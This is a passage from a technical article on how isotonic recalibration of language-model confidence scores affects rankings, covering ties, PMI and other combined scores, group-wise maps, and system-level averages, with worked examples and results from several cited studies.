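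Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a different measure of confidence. They asked each model whether it could answer the question correctly, yes or no, and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the score. This score can take a different value for almost every question, so isotonic regression could create many more ties. Still, ρ changed by no more than 0.01 in 15 of 21 cases. Five of the six larger changes were on AIME and GPQA, the two smallest test sets, and the sixth was for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA.

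Recalibration changed the rankings only slightly, but better rankings were possible. On TriviaQA, a classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on Olmo's internal activations reached a ρ of 0.64, compared with 0.34 for the recalibrated reports.

### Does an unchanged ρ follow from the method?

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, studied language models as judges that grade answers from 1 to 5. They compared 17 methods for bringing these grades closer to human ratings, using four judge models and five datasets. The median ρ between the judges' grades and the human ratings was 0.494 before and after calibration. Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation based on counting pairs, was also unchanged, at 0.450.

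They write that this result "holds by construction" for methods that never reverse the order, including isotonic regression, because such a map cannot reorder items. The result does hold for maps that always rise, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope. It does not follow for isotonic regression, which never reverses the order but can tie grades that used to differ. For example, if answers that a judge graded 3 have an average human rating of 3.4 and those graded 4 have an average of 3.2, isotonic regression merges the two grades.

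Merging grades 3 and 4 would noticeably raise ρ, from 0.494 to about 0.507, if the judge used all five grades equally often and answers with those two grades had the same average rank in the human ratings.

Quantile matching, which Subasic and colleagues recommend, can also create ties. It replaces each grade with the human rating at the same position in the distribution. If the judge gives a 5 to 40% of answers and a 4 to 30%, while human raters give a 5 to 60%, the judge's 4s and 5s both become 5. Rounding can also create ties with any method, and Subasic and colleagues' definition of calibration requires whole-number outputs.

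One likely reason the median did not change is that average human ratings usually rise with each of the judge's five grades, which leaves isotonic regression nothing to merge. The median also covers all methods and datasets, so increases in some cases could offset decreases in others. The result agrees with the small changes in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about isotonic regression in particular.

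### An unexplained gain

The stated confidence that Hayes and colleagues collected is an exception. Isotonic regression raised its AUROC from 0.610 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.624) to 0.644 (0.620 to 0.667), while Platt scaling left it unchanged. Almost all of the gain came from one of the three models:

| Model | Raw AUROC | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.645 | 0.647 |
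| GPT-5.2 | 0.637 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.569 | 0.659 |

Hayes and colleagues do not explain this gain. If the raw and recalibrated figures for Qwen3.5 use the same responses, the formula for the change in AUROC implies that the map must tie at least 18% of all true/false pairs to produce a gain of 0.09. That minimum assumes every tied pair had been in the wrong order. If 30% of the tied pairs had been in the right order, the map would have to tie 45% of all pairs.

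Qwen3.5's accuracy may therefore fall as its stated confidence rises, over a range of confidence that includes many of its answers. This could happen in a test that mixes 20 benchmarks if the model is most confident on some of the benchmarks where it does worst. Plotting accuracy against stated confidence for Qwen3.5 alone would show whether accuracy falls in this way.

The evaluation may also have contributed to the gain. Hayes and colleagues fitted the map on half of the data, but they list the result under the full test set of 1,953 responses. If that figure includes the responses used for fitting, part of the gain is the improvement guaranteed on those responses. If it covers only the other half, the raw and recalibrated scores come from different sets of responses, and some of the difference could be chance.

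Another of their results suggests that they did not evaluate the two scores in the same way. They measured how well each score detects wrong answers with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The best F1 over all cut-offs rose from 0.405 for raw confidence to 0.637 after isotonic regression. Better ranking cannot explain this rise, because any set of answers flagged by a cut-off on the fitted values can also be flagged by a cut-off on raw confidence. Flagging every answer would have scored about 0.64, since 47% of the answers were wrong. The search for the best cut-off on raw confidence probably left out some cut-offs.

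By contrast, isotonic regression fitted on 100 labels lowered the average AUROC of Pinocchio, a trained estimator, from 0.874 to 0.866. This result and those of Yang and colleagues suggest that a gain as large as Qwen3.5's is unusual. An analyst who sees such a gain should check which reports the map has merged, and whether accuracy also falls over that range on new data.

### Breaking ties with the original reports

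Ties cause a practical problem when someone has to choose a fixed number of items. If a reviewer can check 50 answers and the lowest block contains 200, the reviewer cannot use the fitted values to choose which 50 to check. Software that sorts by fitted value will still put the tied answers in some order, often their order in the file.

A user can break the ties by sorting on fitted value first and on original report within each block. Because the map never reverses two items, this restores the original ranking exactly, including its ρ and AUROC. In the eight-item example, the AUROC falls from 0.844 back to 0.75, and the new items at 0.35 and 0.55 are in the right order again. Tie-breaking therefore undoes the gains as well as the losses. A user who does it everywhere could rank by the raw reports instead, although the fitted values remain useful as probabilities.

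Breaking ties at random gives, on average, the same AUROC as leaving the scores tied. A random order is better than the original in blocks where the original is worse than chance, and worse in blocks where the original still contains information. To tell these cases apart, Sood (2025) proposes in *Calibration Where It Counts* computing the share of true/false pairs in a block in which the true item has the higher original report. A share clearly above 0.5 means that tying the scores in that block erased useful information.

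This check requires labelled items that were not used in the fit. On the development set, the share cannot exceed 0.5, as explained earlier, so every block would appear harmless. In the eight-item example, it is 0 for both blocks with mixed outcomes. If the share is 0.6 on new items, the analyst should break ties in that block by the original report. If it is close to 0.5, breaking the ties makes little difference to the quality of the ranking.

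Sood also proposes changing the fit so that it creates fewer ties. One version, Relaxed PAVA, lets the fitted value fall slightly from one report to the next instead of merging the two. This can preserve distinctions inside a block, but the map can then reverse the order of two items. Another version requires the map to rise by a minimum amount near the decision threshold if the data show a real difference there. Elsewhere, the map can still fall slightly. Sood reports no test results for either version. Breaking ties by the original report, by contrast, needs no new method and can be limited to the blocks where new data support it.

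## Why rankings improve when recalibrated probabilities are combined

Many scores combine several numbers. A charity may multiply the chance that someone donates by the likely amount, and a research team may average the probabilities from two models. Recalibrating one of these numbers with isotonic regression can reverse the order of two items in the final ranking, even though it never reverses their order on that number alone. This is the main way isotonic regression can improve a ranking by more than it could by creating ties.

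### A reversal in pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely a label is for one particular input than in general:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y)

The conditional probability P(y|x) is the chance of label y for input x, and the base rate P(y) is how common the label is over the whole dataset. PMI is the natural logarithm of P(y|x)/P(y), so a PMI of 0 means that the input makes no difference to the label's probability, and a PMI of 0.69 means that the label is twice as likely as usual. Ranking by P(y|x) alone favours labels that are common everywhere, and PMI corrects for this by favouring labels that are more likely than usual for this input.

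In the invented example below, a model has reported a conditional probability for each of two items, and the base rates are known.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Reported P(y\|x) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| PMI from the report | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Recalibrated P(y\|x) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| PMI after recalibration | 1.39 | 2.30 |

Based on the reported probabilities, A's label is 8 times as likely as usual and B's is 5 times as likely, so A ranks first. The map lowers A's probability from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises B's from 0.05 to 0.10. A still has the higher conditional probability, but B now ranks first because its label is 10 times as likely as usual, while A's is only 4 times as likely.

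### When the order can change

A has the higher PMI when the ratio of the two conditional probabilities is greater than the ratio of the two base rates. In the example, the base-rate ratio is 10. The ratio of the reported probabilities is 0.80/0.05 = 16, which ranks A first, but recalibration lowers it to 0.40/0.10 = 4, which ranks B first. In general, a map f reverses the order of A and B if the base-rate ratio P(y_A)/P(y_B) lies between s_A/s_B and f(s_A)/f(s_B), where s_A and s_B are the reported probabilities.

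This condition rules out many reversals. If two items have the same label, their base rates have a ratio of 1, and a map that never decreases cannot move the ratio of their conditionals from above 1 to below it. Recalibration therefore cannot reverse the PMI ranking of different texts for a single label, just as it cannot reverse the ranking of a single score. It also cannot reverse the order when the item with the higher report has the rarer label, so a reversal requires that item to have the more common label.

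Items that isotonic regression ties stay tied in a single score, but PMI can still order them. If both reports fall in one block, their ratio becomes 1, so the base rates alone determine the order and the item with the rarer label gets the higher PMI.

Only multiplying all reported probabilities by the same constant preserves the PMI order for every possible pair of base rates. Platt scaling and temperature scaling generally change the ratios between probabilities, so they can reverse PMI rankings too. A Platt fit with a slope of 0.41 and an intercept of −0.98 turns 0.80 into 0.40 and 0.05 into 0.10, as in the example. The improvement comes from correcting the scale, and isotonic regression is one of several ways to do that.

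When probabilities are added or averaged, the ranking depends on the differences between them rather than their ratios. Suppose one model gives answer A a probability of 0.95 and answer B 0.60, while another gives A 0.40 and B 0.60. A averages 0.675 and B averages 0.60, so A ranks first. If the first model's answers at 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, and its 0.60 is accurate, recalibration lowers A's average to 0.55 and leaves B's at 0.60, so B ranks first.

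Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, describe a product of this kind. A charity pays $0.68 to send each request for a donation, so it should write to a person only if the probability of a donation times the expected amount exceeds $0.68. Knowing who is more likely to donate is not enough, because the less likely donor may give more. Suppose a model gives one person a 30% chance of donating $10 and another a 10% chance of donating $20, for expected donations of $3.00 and $2.00. If the correct chances are 6% and 4%, the expected donations are $0.60 and $0.80, so the second person now ranks first and is the only one worth writing to.

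### Why calibrated parts can still give the wrong order

Recalibration makes a report right on average over all the items that received it. The combined score can still be wrong if the quantity combined with the report, such as the label's base rate, also predicts the report's error. Suppose that half of the items reported at 0.80 have common labels, which are right 60% of the time, and half have rare labels, which are right 20% of the time. The calibrated value for all of them is 0.40. Item A is in the common half, and its label has a base rate of 0.10. Its true PMI is log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79, but the calibrated value gives log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39. Item C has a report of 0.05, a correct recalibrated value of 0.10 and a base rate of 0.02, so its true PMI is 1.61 and it should rank below A. The raw reports rank A first, but recalibration reverses the order.

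McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, studied this problem in search advertising, where an auction ranks ads by the advertiser's bid times a predicted click rate. They looked for a map from raw predictions to click rates that would be calibrated on the ads shown and would also produce the most value. Such a map need not exist. In one of their examples, showing an ad costs 1, and the auction shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least 1. All the ads have the same raw prediction:

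- One ad has a click rate of 0.5 and a bid of 2.
- Many ads get a click every time and have a bid of 1.9.
- Equally many never get a click and have a bid of 1.8.

If the predicted click rate is 0.5, the auction shows only the ad whose click rate is 0.5, so the prediction is calibrated, but the net value is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Raising the prediction to 0.54 brings in the ads that always get clicks, each with a net value of 0.9. Nearly every ad shown then gets a click, so 0.54 is far too low to be calibrated. The bids help separate good ads from bad ones, which the prediction cannot do. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that a map can be both calibrated and value-maximising if bids and queries contain no information about click rates beyond the prediction. For PMI, the analogous condition is that the base rate should not help predict whether the conditional report is too high or too low.

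They also show that repeated recalibration can fail to settle when the new data come only from the items chosen. For example, two ads may have the same raw prediction, but one has a click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, while the other has a click rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2. At a predicted rate of 0.7, the auction shows both ads, so the observed rate is 0.4. At a predicted rate of 0.4, it shows only the first, so the observed rate is 0.7 again.

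A live test shows that recalibrating one part can still help. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, applied an isotonic map to the relevance score in Microsoft's search advertising system, which uses the score both as a quality threshold and in the auction ranking. They fitted the map on about 500,000 labelled ads and ran it for 20 days on a random 5% of searches in two regions. The ECE just before the auction fell from 7.8 to 3.1 percentage points in one region and from 8.1 to 2.3 in the other. The system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, the click-through rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and revenue did not change significantly. The test does not separate the effect of reordering ads from that of removing ads that no longer passed the threshold, but the fall in the number of ads suggests that the threshold accounts for much of the result.

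Their study also suggests that the development set should contain items that have passed the same filters as the items to be ranked. The relevance score was well calibrated when the model produced it, with an ECE of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The ECE rose to about 8 only after filters had removed some of the ads. A filter that uses only the score leaves calibration intact, but these filters used other information related to relevance, so the surviving ads with a given score were relevant less often than the average ad with that score. Somani and colleagues therefore fitted the map on the ads that reached the auction. Someone who computes PMI only for shortlisted labels should likewise fit the map on those labels.

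### A test on three datasets

Woodrow and Piech provide the most direct evidence on language models. They asked models for the two parts of PMI and compared the results with PMI computed from human responses. Their three datasets differ in how many labels they have and how many people each figure is based on.

| Dataset | Input x | Label y | Source of the true P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | A cue word | The first word that comes to mind | About 150 participants per cue |
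| ChaosNLI | A pair of sentences | One of 3 relations between them | 100 annotators per pair |
| GoEmotions | A Reddit comment | One of 28 emotion labels | 3 or 5 raters per comment |

The recalibration experiment uses two of the several prompting methods that were tested. In one of them, Direct-Split, the model answers two separate questions. The first is how likely a label is for a given input, and the second, which leaves out the input, is how common the label is overall. PMI is estimated by subtracting the logarithm of the second answer from that of the first.

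PromptNCE changes both questions. For the conditional probability, the model is given a list of candidate labels and divides its probability among them and an extra option, OTHER, which covers everything not on the list. Without OTHER, the listed probabilities would have to add up to 1, so if the list held only two words with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, they would be raised to 0.75 and 0.25. OTHER can take the remaining 0.6 instead. For the base rate, the prompt includes a few example inputs and labels from the dataset but no frequencies.

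Woodrow and Piech ran both methods on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They fitted isotonic maps on 200 development input-label pairs and measured ρ between estimated and true PMI on 500 other pairs. They recalibrated only the conditional probabilities in one version, and also recalibrated the base rates with a separate map in another.

| Method | Recalibration | Words, GPT-5.2 | Words, Claude | ChaosNLI, GPT-5.2 | ChaosNLI, Claude | GoEmotions, GPT-5.2 | GoEmotions, Claude |
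|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Split | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| | Conditional | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | Both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| PromptNCE | None | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| | Conditional | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| | Both | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These runs used lists of K = 25 candidates, while the paper's main results use K = 5, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. This is why the ρ of 0.82 for Claude on ChaosNLI can exceed 0.78, the highest ρ on any dataset in the main results.

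With 500 test pairs, a single ρ in this table has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The gains on GoEmotions, between 0.09 and 0.24, are too large to be noise. On Words, PromptNCE gained 0.05 to 0.07. Direct-Split gained 0.08 with GPT-5.2 but only 0.02 with Claude. On ChaosNLI, ρ did not improve in any case, and it fell by 0.03 for Direct-Split with Claude.

Nearly all the improvement came from the map for the conditional probabilities. Adding a map for the base rates raised ρ by a further 0.05 in one case, lowered it by 0.05 in another, and made almost no difference in the rest. Both 0.05 changes were for GPT-5.2 on GoEmotions, which has only 28 labels, so the base-rate map was fitted to at most 28 different values.

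### The variance ratio

Woodrow and Piech use a variance ratio to explain why the datasets behave so differently:

R = Var[log P(y)] / Var[log P(y|x)]

Both variances come from the human data. When R is well above 1, differences in PMI between items come mostly from the base rates, and when R is close to 0 they come mostly from the conditional probabilities. The last column of the table gives the ρ from ranking pairs by true base rate alone, with the rarest label first.

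| Dataset | Var[log P(y\|x)] | Var[log P(y)] | R | ρ from base rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.87 | 3.35 | 3.9 | 0.86 |
| GoEmotions | 0.29 | 0.77 | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI | 2.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

If the two parts were unrelated, the ordinary correlation between PMI and the negative log base rate would be √(R/(1 + R)), which is 0.89 for Words, 0.85 for GoEmotions and 0.25 for ChaosNLI. The observed values are somewhat lower, probably because labels that are common overall also tend to have higher conditional probabilities, which offsets part of the advantage PMI gives to rare labels.

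The design of the datasets helps explain their ratios. Base rates on Words span several orders of magnitude because a few words, such as "water", are frequent responses and most are very rare. ChaosNLI has only three labels, so its base rates cannot differ much. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which introduced ChaosNLI, also took its sentence pairs from items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Each pair was then labeled by 100 new annotators, so a label's share can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

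R predicts which part a model has to get right. An earlier version of Woodrow and Piech's paper, with the same uncorrected PromptNCE scores as the table above, shows this for a method that prompts the model only for the conditional probability. Subtracting the log of the model's own base-rate estimates raised the method's ρ from 0.33 to 0.64 on Words and from 0.18 to 0.45 on GoEmotions. On ChaosNLI, ρ was 0.73 with or without the base rates.

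The ratio also explains why recalibration did not improve the ranking on ChaosNLI. The base rates there are all similar, so PMI ranks pairs almost as a single score would, and isotonic regression can do little to that ranking except create ties. Ties that form by chance on 200 pairs can lower ρ slightly.

Calculating R requires the true probabilities, so it can be used to explain a result afterwards but not to predict whether the method will work on unlabelled data. R also describes only the true PMI. The ranking a model produces depends on how widely its own reports vary, which may be quite different.

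### What lies behind the gain on GoEmotions

On GoEmotions the base rates matter more than the conditional probabilities, yet correcting the conditionals raised ρ. Woodrow and Piech conclude that calibration error matters most clearly where the conditional estimates are weakest. A more specific explanation fits their figures, though they did not test it. The raw conditional reports may vary so widely that they outweigh the base rates. A map that narrows their spread would then improve the ranking mainly by allowing the base rates to determine the order.

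Two of the reported results support this inference. True base rates alone reach a ρ of 0.77. Combining them with Claude's raw PromptNCE conditionals makes the ranking much worse, lowering ρ to 0.55.

The rating procedure also suggests strong shrinkage. *GoEmotions* (2020) assigned three raters to each comment, and two more if no two of the first three agreed on an emotion. PMI is finite only for labels that at least one rater chose. With at most five raters per comment, every true conditional probability in Woodrow and Piech's benchmark is at least 1/5, unless they smoothed the shares. The fitted values of an isotonic map are averages of the true values, so they are also at least 1/5. Reports of 0.02 and 0.90 differ by 3.8 on the log scale, but after recalibration no two values can differ by more than log 5 ≈ 1.6.

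We can roughly estimate how much this could matter. In the earlier version of the paper, Claude's PromptNCE reports on GoEmotions had a ρ of 0.33 with the true conditionals and 0.74 with the true base rates. We treat these as ordinary correlations and assume that the conditional and base-rate parts are unrelated and that the base-rate reports have the right spread. The true log conditionals have a standard deviation of 0.53. If the reported ones have a standard deviation of 1.5, a value chosen to match the uncorrected score, the correlation between estimated and true PMI is 0.47.

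Calibrated reports with the same accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.33 × 0.53 = 0.18, and the correlation would be 0.65, close to the 0.66 that Woodrow and Piech measured. Leaving out the conditional reports would give 0.63. On these assumptions, the base rates account for nearly all of the gain, though the assumptions are crude. For Words, the same calculation gives a correlation of at most 0.69, but the measured value after recalibration was 0.76, so the conditional reports probably contribute more there than the calculation implies.

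Ranking the 500 test pairs by the model's own base-rate estimates alone would show whether the recalibrated conditionals improve the ranking. If that produced a ρ near 0.67 on GoEmotions, the conditionals would be adding almost nothing. The same comparison is useful for any combined score, since holding one part constant shows whether the ranking gets worse without it.

Woodrow and Piech say that the most natural use of PMI is to pick the best label for a given text, but their ρ compares pairs that involve different texts. A score dominated by base rates can have a high ρ and still pick the rarest labels for almost every text.

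The development set could make this worse if it contains only labels that some rater chose, because the map is then fitted without examples of very low conditional probabilities. A user who then scores all 28 emotions for a comment will give even absurd labels a conditional probability of at least 0.2. A label with a base rate of 0.005 would get a PMI of at least log(0.2/0.005) = 3.7 whatever the comment was about. The development set should therefore include labels that no rater chose, with a true conditional probability of 0. Any fitted values of 0 must then be replaced with a small positive number before taking logarithms. For the base rates in Words, 0.01 would be much too large, because most of them are between 0.00001 and 0.0001 according to Woodrow and Piech's prompt.

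Woodrow and Piech present the recalibrated scores as a bound on what better calibration could achieve, and use the experiment to diagnose how much of the error comes from scale. Recalibration is not part of their method, PromptNCE, which they designed for cases where no true PMI is available, because fitting the maps requires that kind of data. Someone with 200 labelled pairs can use the maps directly, but should compare the result with other uses of those labels, such as estimating the base rates by counting.

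### Combinations of judges and of vision systems

Other studies have found smaller effects. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) combined up to ten language-model judges that scored summaries and answers, using a trained model to choose and weight the judges for each text. The researchers fitted an isotonic map to each judge's scores on each dataset, then retrained the weighting model on the corrected scores. Kendall's tau between the combined scores and human scores rose from 0.67 to 0.69 when judging whether sources supported the answers, and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 when judging whether summaries were complete. Repeated runs of the uncorrected system varied by similar amounts, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

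For several weak judges, the map was flat on at least one dataset. Llama 3.2, for example, had a tau of 0.09 on the task about sources, and after calibration it gave every answer in a dataset the same score. Adding a constant to a weighted sum doesn't change the order, so recalibration removed this judge from the ranking for that dataset. A plain average of all ten judges might have improved a good deal as a result. The system in this study already chose judges text by text, so the weak ones probably had little influence even before recalibration.

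The maps could also make good judges worse. On one set of summaries, tau for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which the researchers attribute to the map turning many scores of 5 into 4.

*Representation Before Weighting* (2026) combined two vision systems that recognise objects in three-dimensional scans. Recalibration cut their ECEs from 29% to 1.5% and from 43% to 0.7%, but using the calibrated confidence to weight the systems scored 34.51 on the main measure, slightly below the 34.87 of a plain average. The researchers point out that a good combination also depends on which kinds of object each system can recognise and on whether the two make the same mistakes, neither of which calibration measures.

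## Separate maps for separate groups, and rankings of whole systems

A base rate can change the order of two items because it adds information the reported probability lacks. An item's group, such as its subject or the model that answered it, can do the same. If an analyst fits a separate isotonic map for each group, an item can rank above an item from another group even if its reported probability was lower.

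### One map or two

Suppose a model reports 0.9 for every geography answer and is right 50% of the time, and reports 0.7 for every history answer and is right 80% of the time. If there are equal numbers of answers from each subject, a single isotonic map assigns 0.65 to both, because accuracy falls as the reported probability rises and an isotonic map can't decrease. Fitting a separate map for each subject gives history answers 0.8 and geography answers 0.5, which ranks them correctly.

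With 100 answers per subject, there are 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 5,000 of these pairs, the two answers come from different subjects.

| Score | Cross-subject pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | 1,000 of 5,000 | 0.34 |
| One map | all tied | 0.50 |
| Two maps | 4,000 of 5,000 | 0.66 |

Separate maps keep the order within each subject, apart from ties, so any gain beyond the effect of ties has to come from pairs that span two subjects. These pairs make up a larger share of all true/false pairs as the number of subjects grows. With ten subjects of equal size and equal accuracy, the share is 90%.

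Two groups can differ a good deal in calibration and still have their average reports in the right order. The order is wrong only when the less accurate group is more overconfident by more than the difference in accuracy. In the example, reports are 40 points too high for geography and 10 points too low for history, and this 50-point difference exceeds the 30-point difference in accuracy.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was the opposite case. Both its calibration and its accuracy were far worse on the hard factual questions than on the competition mathematics problems. Even if all its calibration error on the factual questions were overconfidence, its average reported probability there would be only about 0.40, far below its average for mathematics. Separate maps would therefore correct the factual probabilities but do little to the order of the two sets. Yang and colleagues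 also measured ρ within each dataset, so the small changes they found after recalibration do not show how separate maps affect a ranking that mixes datasets.

Separate maps require more labels, because every group needs its own development set. The analyst also has to know the groups in advance and assign each new item to one. If the groups were history and geography, a question about historical borders could belong to either, and a question about chemistry would have no map.

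In the geography and history example, the subject alone determines the final ranking. A fair test of group-wise maps therefore includes a simpler baseline that gives every item its group's average accuracy. If the maps do not rank items better than this baseline, the reports add nothing useful to the ranking.

The separate maps for each judge in *Who Judges the Judge?* served the same purpose, because some judges consistently scored lower or higher than human annotators.

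### When the mix of tasks changes

A pooled AUROC depends on how many items come from each group, so two maps would add nothing for a user who asks only history questions. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) asked whether one confidence score can beat another in every task and still lose when the tasks are pooled.

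A score can have the higher AUROC in every task and the lower AUROC overall, as a construction from their paper shows. Suppose there are four tasks of equal size in which half the answers are right. Score A gives every wrong answer 4 and every right answer 5 in the first task, 8 and 9 in the second, 12 and 13 in the third, and 16 and 17 in the fourth. Within each task its AUROC is 1. Across tasks, the answer from the later task always has the higher score, so only half of those pairs are in the right order. A quarter of all pairs fall within one task, so the pooled AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A score B that orders 70% of pairs correctly, both within and across tasks, has an AUROC of 0.70, which is lower than A's in every task but higher than A's overall.

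To see whether this happens with real scores, Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B to two sets of general questions, a set of mathematics problems and a set of questions about short texts. Each answer had 35 uncertainty scores, such as the probability of its wording, giving 595 pairs of scores to compare. They used about half of the answers for choosing and fitting, and the rest for confirmation.

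On the confirmation half, one score beat the other in all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs. In 66 of those 239, the winner lost under some mix of the tasks. In one such pair, the probability of the answer's wording led a score that measures agreement among several sampled answers by at least 0.014 in every task. It led by 0.080 when the four tasks had equal weight but trailed by 0.079 in another mix.

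These reversals depend heavily on how the answers were marked. The main analysis used the marks released with the data, which on one task counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. Of 62 reversals found on the first half of the data, 55 also appeared on the second half with the same marks, but only 13 held up under all three marking methods tested. The 66 reversals also occur under the least favourable mix, which a real population may never have.

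The researchers then aligned the scores by replacing each one with its rank among the same method's scores on the same task in the first half of the data. All 66 reversals disappeared, and the 140 within-task AUROCs (35 methods on four tasks) did not change. In the constructed example, alignment gives wrong answers one value and right answers a higher one in every task, which raises A's pooled AUROC from 0.625 to 1.

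According to the paper, this works because, when each method's scores have the same distribution in every task, the difference between two methods' pooled AUROCs is a weighted sum of their within-task differences, with no negative weights. A method with the higher AUROC in every task therefore also has the higher pooled AUROC, whatever the mix of tasks. On real data the distributions match only approximately, because the ranks come from one half of the answers and the test uses the other half.

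Like isotonic regression, this alignment never reverses the order of answers within a task, but it uses no labels, creates no ties and is not designed to produce correct probabilities. It also removes information about which tasks are harder. In the geography and history example, every answer within a subject has the same report, so alignment would put both subjects at the same middle rank. The AUROC would be 0.50, better than the 0.34 of the raw reports but well below the 0.66 of two isotonic maps. Movahhedrad and colleagues did not test isotonic maps, so it is unknown whether these would also have removed the 66 reversals.

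Alignment is not always needed either. The same researchers compared four confidence scores for an image classifier on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. They grouped the damage into four families. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the same score performed best in every family. All 15 results held on new images for every mix of families, with or without alignment.

### Adding response length before the isotonic step

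Some of the information that separates items does not come in groups. Judges that grade written responses often favour long ones, and length varies continuously. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, deal with this in two stages:

1. Fit a smooth function that predicts the true quality score from the judge's score and the length of the response.
2. Rank the responses by this prediction, then fit isotonic regression from rank to true score.

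The isotonic step cannot reverse the order of the predictions, so any new order comes from the first stage. If the judge gives a long response 0.80 and a short one 0.75, but overrates long responses, the first stage can rank the short one higher.

To test the method, they ranked five systems by the average quality of their answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, provided the ground-truth scores, so the results measure agreement with a stronger model, not with people. The table averages results over 25 combinations of sample size and share of responses scored by GPT-5, with 50 runs of each.

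| Judge scores | Pairs of systems in the right order | Best system identified | Typical error of a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Isotonic on score alone | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Two stages, with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Isotonic regression on the score alone removed most of the error in scale, but most of the improvement in pairwise order came from adding length, which made the averages slightly less accurate. Of the ten pairs among the five systems, the average number misordered per run fell from 0.91 to 0.82 with isotonic regression alone, and to 0.56 with length added. Two of the systems were the same model with different random seeds, and that pair probably accounted for many of the remaining errors.

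### Ranking systems by their average score

The isotonic map that used only the judge's score, with no separate groups, still changed the order of some systems because a system's rank depends on the average of many scores. In the invented example below, two systems have two responses each, and the map changes scores of 0.10, 0.5 and 0.85 to 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9.

| | Raw scores | Raw average | Recalibrated scores | Recalibrated average |
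|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.10, 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.475 |

A ranks first on the raw scores, but B ranks first after recalibration, although the map preserves the order of all the individual scores. The map is steeper above 0.5 than below it, so B gains more from its high score than it loses from its low one. A map that gets steeper as scores rise favours systems with widely spread scores over systems with even scores, and a map that flattens out does the reverse. A single straight-line map with a positive slope cannot change the order of averages.

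For some pairs of systems, no isotonic map can reverse the ranking by average score. Suppose systems A and B have equal numbers of responses, and each system's scores are sorted from lowest to highest. If A's score is at least as high as B's at every position, no map that never decreases can put B's average above A's. In the example, A is ahead on the lower scores and behind on the higher ones, so the order depends on the map. An analyst can run this check before collecting any labels.

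### A jury for medical diagnoses

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) used isotonic maps in a ranking of ten models. The models diagnosed 300 real cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg, and panels of two specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. A jury of three language models scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, clinical reasoning and patient safety.

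The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists. To correct this, the researchers used 330 human scores, 300 for diagnoses by language models and 30 for diagnoses made on the hospital's wards. They fitted a separate isotonic map for each jury member on each of the four scores, 12 maps in all.

The order of the models hardly changed. On a composite that excluded clinical reasoning, which the ward records lacked, the order stayed the same apart from ties in the published figures, with GPT-5.1 first and the ward diagnoses last. On the composite of all four scores, two models moved up. The table shows the six leading models on this composite, first on all the cases each model answered and then on the 195 cases that all ten answered.

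| Model | Raw, all cases | Recalibrated, all cases | Raw, shared cases | Recalibrated, shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.41 | 4.04 | 3.38 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.32 | 4.01 | 3.30 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 3.98 | 3.24 | 3.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.27 | 3.97 | 3.27 | 3.99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.99 | 3.21 | 3.98 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.99 | 3.21 | 3.95 |

On all cases, GPT-5 Mini and o3 each pass both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by 0.01 or 0.02 points. On the shared cases, only one of these four reversals remains, with GPT-5 Mini ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.01 points. Bassett and colleagues put the uncertainty of a model's mean score at about 3%, or roughly 0.1 points. The maps do produce these reversals, but differences this small are not evidence that GPT-5 Mini or o3 diagnoses better than the models it passed.

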